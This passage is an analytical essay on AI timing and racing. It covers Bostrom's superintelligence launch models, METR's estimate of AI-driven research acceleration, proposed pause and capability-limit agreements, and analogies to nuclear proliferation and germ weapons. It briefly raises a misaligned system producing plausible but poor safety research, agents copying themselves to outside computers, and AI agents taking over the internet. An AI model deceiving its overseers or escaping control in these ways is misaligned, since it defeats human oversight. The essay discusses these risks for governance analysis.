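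(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The break-even risk is therefore 1 minus the ratio of life expectancy without superintelligence to life expectancy with it. It is so high because life expectancy with superintelligence is assumed to be 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

A high break-even risk does not make an immediate launch the best choice, because safety research could lower the risk first. In Bostrom's next model, people wait as long as another year of safety work helps them more than another year of ordinary deaths hurts them. Leaving out a small correction, they should wait while

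r × P > m × (1 − P).

P is the current risk of catastrophe, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m is a person's yearly chance of dying (2.5%). The left side is the yearly fall in risk. The right side is the chance that a person dies during the year but would have survived the launch.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current value each year. The model's best launch date is then 9.4 years away, when the risk is still about 19%. About a fifth of the people now alive would have died by then. If the risk starts at 5%, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. The same is true if the risk starts at 95% and safety work doesn't reduce it, because waiting would then bring no benefit.

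Other assumptions lead to more cautious results. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice in the model is never to launch when the risk stays at 50%, and the wait in the earlier example rises to 11.3 years.

Bostrom's advice to hurry and then pause comes from a version of his analysis in which the pace of safety research changes. Before a more capable system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have it, they can study it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then diminishing returns.

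Bostrom summarises the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a hypothetical example of its advantage, safety work done before the system exists cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year. Halving the risk then takes about 6.6 years, during which a person has a 15% chance of dying. If researchers could instead halve the risk in the first six months after building the system, a person would have only a 1.2% chance of dying during that time.

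He also models a pause in which safety tests determine the launch date. In his example, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing catastrophe, so one with a 20% risk would pass three tests in a row about half the time. Such tests identify terrible systems but not moderately dangerous ones. They also help only if developers act on a bad result.

### Who counts in the calculation?

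Bostrom explicitly counts only people who are alive now, which makes the paper mainly an argument about benefits. He mentions that superintelligence could reduce other threats to humanity, but longer lives account for nearly all of the result.

His formula gives a very different result for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. For that person, m is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, since ordinary deaths do not end humanity. Suppose this chance is 0.1% and a successful superintelligence would remove it. With the same safety progress as before, the best wait rises from about 9 years to 38, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 1%. Diminishing returns would make such a long wait less useful, but the best launch date would still depend mostly on whose losses count. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work found very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered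 existential risk and future generations counted.

Häggström objects strongly to leaving those generations out. He suspects the restriction lets Bostrom argue for haste and then disown the argument as merely a calculation from one point of view. He also doubts the model captures what living people want, since many care about descendants they will never meet and few would accept a large chance of everyone dying in exchange for a thousand years of life. Above all, he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

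Bostrom had anticipated part of this. In an opening note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that the paper omits important factors and says he has put off an analysis based on existential risk, which "might never get done". He also states in the conclusion that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

Bostrom replied more fully to a related objection from a forum reader, who pointed out that the simple model cannot distinguish a 97% chance that everyone dies from a certainty that 97% of people die while the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, yet the first is worse for anyone who cares about future generations, because it probably leaves no survivors. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable, and that his later models add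 some of the missing considerations. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same.

This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it does not answer Häggström's point about consent, and it leaves Bostrom's argument with little bearing on whether faster AI makes extinction less likely. The idea of a brief pause is more useful, because it would also appeal to people who reject Bostrom's way of counting.

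### What automated safety research would have to achieve

Using AI to speed up safety research does not make a launch safer if capability research speeds up just as much. Suppose that, without AI's help, a dangerous capability would take 24 months to develop and the safeguards for it would take 36. The table shows what happens if AI speeds up each kind of research by a different amount.

| Speed-up of research | Capability arrives after | Safety work done by then | Pause needed to finish it |
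|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 67% | 12 months |
| Both twice as fast | 12 months | 67% | 6 months |
| Capability 2 times, safety 1.5 times | 12 months | 50% | 12 months |
| Capability 2 times, safety 3 times | 12 months | 100% | None |

If safety and capability research both go twice as fast, developers reach the dangerous capability with as much safety work unfinished as before. They benefit only if they stop and finish that work, which now takes six months instead of twelve. The safety claim therefore holds only if AI speeds up safety work more than capability work, or if developers pause to finish the safety work.

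Bostrom expects safety research to improve suddenly after the system arrives, which would shorten the pause further. If the new system let researchers finish the remaining 12 months of work at ten times the old pace, they would need about five weeks. But they would still have to hold the system back for those five weeks and trust its help. A misaligned system might produce poor safety research that looked good, so people would have to check the work of a system more capable than themselves.

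Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full self-improvement could increase the risk of losing control of AI. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear self-improvement for this reason, since nobody knows whether alignment would keep up with other abilities.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

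The estimate is uncertain. METR's main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) explains that other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR based its conclusion partly on stronger evidence that it could not publish. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

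For overall AI progress to double in pace, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress also depends on computing power for training, so software would have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, which AI does not supply. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour needed is the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times as much. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelve.

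Safety research could gain more than capability research from this extra labour, because some safety research needs little computing power. Suppose AI made safety researchers ten times faster at everything they do, while capability progress only doubled. If half of the safety work stayed at human speed, such as judging whether a reassuring result is trustworthy, safety research would go only 1.8 times as fast overall. It would fall behind capability once more than about 44% of the work had to be done at the old pace. A reader of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa observes that a similar limit applies to programming. If coding takes half of a team's time, even instant coding can at most double what the team achieves.

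Nobody has published a reliable estimate of that share for alignment. METR's result gives some reason for concern, because it applies to well-specified tasks. Developers can easily tell whether a model answers more benchmark questions correctly, and AI agents can try thousands of changes until the score rises. It is much harder to tell whether a model has good intentions.

OpenAI's figures suggest that agents' success depends on more than how easy a task is to score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished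 models, although programmers can test such code. These rates show that automated research is useful but uneven. Monitoring a training run helps with both alignment and capability, so the rates don't measure which gains more.

A company that plans to pause at a dangerous point also has to notice when it gets there. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the report expressed less certainty, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic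 said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on the models it expected to build.

### Safety methods that make models more useful

Safety research can also directly make AI more capable. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, partly as a step towards AI that does what people want. In their method, people compare pairs of outputs, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Long Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

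The method did make models better at following instructions, which is part of alignment. It also helped turn a research tool into ChatGPT, whose success drew money and competitors into the race. Making AI safer can therefore also make it more capable, which offsets some of the gain in safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become generally more capable, so a company can appear to make progress on safety just by building a stronger model.

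Some safety work, such as building a monitor that stops an AI agent from copying itself to an outside computer, does little to make AI more capable. Automated research could favour safety if companies assigned their AI agents to this kind of work. Companies can reassign agents faster than they could retrain human staff, but competition gives them a reason to keep most agents working on capability.

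### Do careful developers have to lead?

A lead in AI protects people only if the leading company uses it to take extra precautions. Bostrom likes this approach because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he thinks current leads are a few months at most. The company in the earlier example, which needed a six-month pause but led by three months, would run out of time halfway through. Developing AI faster doesn't lengthen the lead either. If both companies double their pace, the rival closes a three-month gap in six weeks.

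Critics say Anthropic has joined the race without committing to such a pause. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop commitments to pause unilaterally. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI developed faster, so the number of signatures does not measure support for any one alternative.

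Anthropic's position has some logic, because a company that paused alone would lose its influence over regulation, industry practice and the safety of the leading models if a rival simply took over. But the same reasoning removes much of the value of leading. If no company will pause while others continue, the leader cannot gain time by being cautious, and each new competitor gives the rest another reason to hurry. The case for Anthropic then depends on whether it handles the same capabilities more safely than the company that would replace it, and on whether it makes a joint slowdown more likely.

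Amodei has tried to slow AI development. On 12 September, he warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, 2026). He wanted the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 2026). A few days later, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for AI, gave the opposite advice: "Run as fast as you can" (quoted in Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026).

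On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but companies could pass each one only after showing they had adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Such an agreement would make the pause in the table possible without giving the lead to a rival that had also signed. It would also weaken the argument that careful companies have to race.

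The proposal needs a measure of ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if ten options were equally likely.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan therefore expects a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

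Several measures together would be harder to evade, especially if outside evaluators tested the models before release and during internal use. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company can give outsiders enough access to estimate its pace. But an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would not bind developers elsewhere, and the best open Chinese model was only six to seven months behind on hacking tasks.

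## When does the argument prove too much?

AI companies often reason that others will build dangerous systems anyway, so careful people should build them too. The same reasoning would support building almost any weapon, which is a warning sign that it *proves too much*. An argument proves too much if it would also establish a conclusion that the person making it rejects. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God must exist, because the greatest conceivable being would be less great if it did not exist. A monk named Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. His reply gave readers a reason to look for a faulty step in Anselm's argument, though it did not identify one.

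In its simplest form, the case for more technology is that a danger exists, so people should advance the technology that causes it. By the same reasoning, more countries should build nuclear weapons, and if one government might be turning smallpox into a weapon, every government should do so. Hardly anyone who wants faster AI or vaccine research would accept the conclusion about smallpox, and most would reject the one about nuclear weapons. This version of the argument relies only on the first of the five premises, that the danger is here or coming anyway. Advocates who reject these conclusions have to show that the other four premises hold for their own technology and fail for nuclear and germ weapons.

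This kind of objection does not work on people who accept the unwelcome conclusion. For nuclear weapons, some serious people do.

### Would more nuclear states make the world safer?

The best known of them was the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he argued that a slow spread would make war less likely. Before nuclear weapons, leaders often went to war unsure whether they would win but fairly confident that their country would survive defeat. Leaders who face a nuclear enemy can't be confident of that. They also don't need accurate estimates to see the danger, since it hardly matters whether a war would destroy two of their cities or ten. Waltz thought this would prevent the miscalculations that start many wars.

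He also thought that a small nuclear force was enough if it could survive an attack, so a threatened country might avoid a ruinous race in conventional arms. He noted that a nuclear China had not behaved recklessly, although people had expected it to. He opposed a rapid spread of nuclear weapons because states need time to learn to live with them, but he concluded that a measured spread was "more to be welcomed than feared".

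Waltz therefore named a countermeasure, the threat of retaliation, and explained how it would work, instead of relying on the stripped-down argument. To refute him, a critic has to show that the threat would fail.

Scott Sagan, who studied nuclear accidents, tried to do so in a book he wrote with Waltz, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Sagan and Waltz 2003). He argues that deterrence is stable only if nobody attacks a rival that is still building its first bombs, each side's weapons can survive a first strike, and nobody sets one off by accident or without permission. Waltz expected states to meet these conditions because it is in their interest. Sagan replies that military organisations run the weapons and have their own habits and interests.

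Sagan tests this on the United States, where civilian control is strong. In 1953 General Nathan Twining urged the Joint Chiefs of Staff to be ready for general war before the Soviet Union could destroy the country. The following year, the chiefs said they could guarantee success in a nuclear war only if it came before the Soviets had plenty of bombs. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both rejected preventive war. The navy's leaders did not want missile submarines, which later did much to discourage a first strike, and supporters needed the backing of a civilian committee. Sagan doubts that civilians could overrule officers like this in a country like Pakistan, where the army has governed for more than half of the state's history.

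Later events support Sagan on the first condition. Waltz considered attacks on new nuclear programmes unlikely, because the attacker would have to keep repeating them or occupy the country. But Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of these attacks led to nuclear war, but they show that the transition to having nuclear weapons is risky. In *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, Toby Dalton (2026) thinks a new nuclear state would remain exposed until it had perhaps 100 weapons that could survive an attack.

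The evidence on how states behave once they have the bomb is more mixed. India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and again in 2025. Waltz's supporters can point out that both conflicts stayed limited, but his critics can reply that they still happened. Waltz's *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb* (2012) applied his theory to Iran. Colin Kahl agreed that a nuclear Iran could probably be deterred from using the weapon, but in an exchange with Waltz he cited research suggesting that new nuclear states are often more reckless.

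Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate "a completely unfair fight", because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. If five pairs of hostile nuclear states each had a 0.1% chance per year of a nuclear war, the chance of at least one within a century would be about 39%. With ten pairs it would be 63%, and keeping it at 39% would require halving the risk for each pair.

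Waltz also accepts some added chance of nuclear war in exchange for fewer conventional wars. That might save lives on average, but humanity can recover from a conventional war and might not recover from a large nuclear one. Spreading nuclear weapons is therefore a poor way to reduce existential risk unless it also makes nuclear war less likely.

The idea has supporters again. Chevreuil (2026), in a paper for the think tank CSIS, dates the renewed American discussion of letting allies go nuclear to Donald Trump's first term. Jacobin's *The Return of Nuclear Proliferation* (2025) attacks an article in *Foreign Affairs* that proposed arming Germany, Japan and Canada. Dalton counts six friends of the United States, including Poland and South Korea, where there is some public debate about the option.

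Supporters of this plan assume that weapons can spread only to friends, but Pakistan is a bad precedent. In 1981 Waltz suggested that leaving Pakistan's nuclear programme alone might even slow the spread, by showing other countries that if they built weapons, their rivals could too. The United States overlooked the programme during the 1980s because it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistan then became a source of technology for the bomb programmes of North Korea, Iran and Libya.

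### When every cure needs another cure

If new nuclear states are dangerous because their weapons are unsafe, older ones could share locks and safer designs with them. Sagan favours sharing devices that only improve safety, but warns that a broader programme could backfire. Governments that believed their weapons were safe might build more of them and keep them ready to launch, creating a new danger that would also need a remedy.

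How much this matters depends on the amount of danger each cure creates. Call it r, the new danger as a fraction of the danger that the cure removes. If the first danger has size 1, its cure creates a danger of size r, the next cure creates one of size r × r, and so on. The total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), as long as r is below 1.

A danger's size here means the cumulative risk it adds before its cure is in place. The table assumes a size of 0.1 for the first danger, which on its own would leave a 90% chance of survival.

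| New danger per cure (r) | Total, compared with the first danger | Chance of lasting survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times | 88% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 82% |
| 0.9 | 10 times | 37% |
| 1 | No limit | 0 |

Anyone who judged each cure separately would approve one that creates 90% as much danger as it removes. But after ten such cures, the latest danger is still 35% as large as the first. To last, a society needs r, the ratio of danger created to danger removed, to be well below 1.

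In practice, r varies from one cure to the next, and one very bad cure, such as CFCs in refrigeration, can outweigh many good ones. Suppose the first cure creates 20 times the danger it removes, and every later cure creates only 0.2 times the danger it removes. The total danger is then 1 + 20/(1 − 0.2), or 26 times the first danger, and the chance of survival falls to 7%. A good average record is therefore only weak evidence that the next cure will be safe.

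Nobody has measured r for the technologies that matter most here. It may well have been above 1 for the early missile defences, which helped to justify many extra warheads, and it is probably close to zero for air filters. The regress is a reason to prefer cures that create little danger, and to stop when the only cure available is worse than the problem. It doesn't justify leaving a lasting danger alone, because a danger that never ends also adds up without limit.

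### Will someone build it anyway?

The first premise often goes unexamined. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that both senators and company executives treated further AI progress as unstoppable. But in many cases people could have built something dangerous and did not.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Waltz counted seven in 1981, including India and Israel, and cited an estimate that more than forty countries could build such weapons. Forty-five years later there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Dalton gives much of the credit to treaties, alliances and American pressure, while Waltz thought that most countries saw little reason to want the bomb. On either explanation, being able to build a weapon did not make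 building it inevitable.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists other technologies that people have held back, such as human cloning and heritable changes to the genes of embryos. Restraint on editing embryos has not been perfect. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison. But his work did not start an industry. The list also wrongly includes biological weapons since about the 1940s.

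The United States gave up germ weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned their development and possession but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, the programme's former deputy head, has written that he assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old weapons sites in 1991 and found no evidence of it.

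The Soviet Union was a leading member of the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned a whole class of weapons, but it broke the treaty for about two decades without anyone proving it. This is the strongest historical evidence against relying on restraint. Violations of this ban were especially hard to detect, because the equipment used to make germ weapons can also make vaccines and can be hidden in a small building.

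But the Soviet violation does not show that the United States should have built germ weapons too. "Someone will build it anyway" can mean that at least one government will, or that the danger will be just as great whatever anyone else does. Only the first was true. A second large programme would have meant more laboratories that could leak, more people who knew how to make the weapons, and more reason for other countries to join in. Alibek's account suggests that believing the weapons were inevitable also helped to make them so, because Soviet officials could justify their work by pointing to a rival programme that did not exist.

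### Delay without a permanent ban

Even if every important technology arrives eventually, when it arrives can matter. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that banning particular technologies could not work in the long run because they are too intertwined. He thought secrecy might last "perhaps half a decade". He meant this as a criticism of secrecy, but a five-year delay can be valuable.

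In the earlier example, a dangerous capability arrives twenty years before its countermeasure. Delaying only the capability by five years cuts the period of exposure to fifteen years, while delaying both by five years just postpones the same twenty years of exposure. A delay therefore helps most if protective work continues in the meantime.

In 1974 a group of biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might be dangerous. The halt lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where scientists agreed on safety rules instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the conference as evidence that scientists may accept limits voluntarily. Researchers also developed a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape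 would do little harm. Work on recombinant DNA then went ahead and produced human insulin within a few years. Because the halt was short and the risks turned out to be smaller than many had feared, this case is weaker evidence about technologies that governments or companies badly want.

Restrictions can also delay protective technologies. The same paper notes that until 1996, American arms-export rules held back the private development and use of encryption, which the government classed as a defence article. As a result, many people went without encryption that could have protected them.

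### A ban that also forbids the cure

The argument for banning every technology that might be catastrophic also proves too much. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) examines a strong version of "better safe than sorry", which requires regulation whenever harm is possible, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that the principle "leads in no direction at all", because it forbids inaction too.

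Drug regulation is his most familiar example. Requiring long trials protects patients from unsafe medicines, but some people die while they wait for good ones. A country that bans nuclear power removes the chance of a reactor accident but may burn more coal. In both cases the strong principle forbids the rule that it seems to require. It also forbids both pursuing and giving up vaccine research that uses modified viruses, because the research could cause an outbreak and giving it up could leave people defenceless in a pandemic.

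Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice the risks of new things more than the risks of doing without them, and because they imagine that nature is kind. He doesn't object to weaker versions, whose only claim is that a lack of proof doesn't justify ignoring a threat. He suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence legal controls.

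Defenders of precaution reply that he attacks a position few people hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that most versions apply only to severe harms, and that the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. One careful version, by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, uses the *maximin* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is far too cautious as a general rule, because someone following it would choose an option worth 7 or 6 over one worth 15 or 5, however unlikely the 5 is. Gardiner would use it only when four conditions hold: nobody can estimate the probabilities, the safe option is acceptable and people care little about gaining more, the alternatives could have unacceptable results, and the threat is realistic.

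These conditions answer much of Sunstein's objection. A ban on making mirror bacteria meets them because the world loses little by never having the bacteria, but a ban on vaccine research does not, because the worst outcome without vaccines is also unacceptable. If both building a technology and giving it up could lead to catastrophe, maximin cannot rule out either on the ground that the other is safe, so people have to compare the risks as best they can.

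### Five questions to ask

Each of the five premises suggests a question about any proposal to advance a technology for the sake of safety:

1. If we hold back, will the danger still arrive about as soon and on about the same scale?
2. What exactly is the countermeasure, and why should it work?
3. Will this work bring the countermeasure forward by more than it brings the danger forward, and could safer work do the same?
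4. Who will put the countermeasure to use, and can they do it in time?
5. How much new danger will it create, once users and rivals have reacted?

The repair to DNA screening does well on these questions. AI tools for designing proteins were already in use, so the researchers could not have removed the danger by doing nothing. They knew what the countermeasure was and could develop it without making anything dangerous. The case is weakest on deployment, because some suppliers do not screen orders at all. Announcing the gap could have helped attackers, but the researchers repaired most of it first.

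If American officials had discovered the Soviet germ programme in 1975 and restarted their own in response, they would have had a fair case on the first question, since the danger was real and growing without them. Their case would have failed on the second, because a germ weapon does not protect anyone from germs and the United States could already threaten nuclear retaliation. Making antibiotic-resistant strains would have put the danger further ahead of the medicine, while work on vaccines and detectors could have continued without a weapons programme. Using the weapon would have started an epidemic. Each new plant could have leaked as the one in Sverdlovsk did, and Soviet officials, who already believed the United States had a germ weapons programme, would have had proof.
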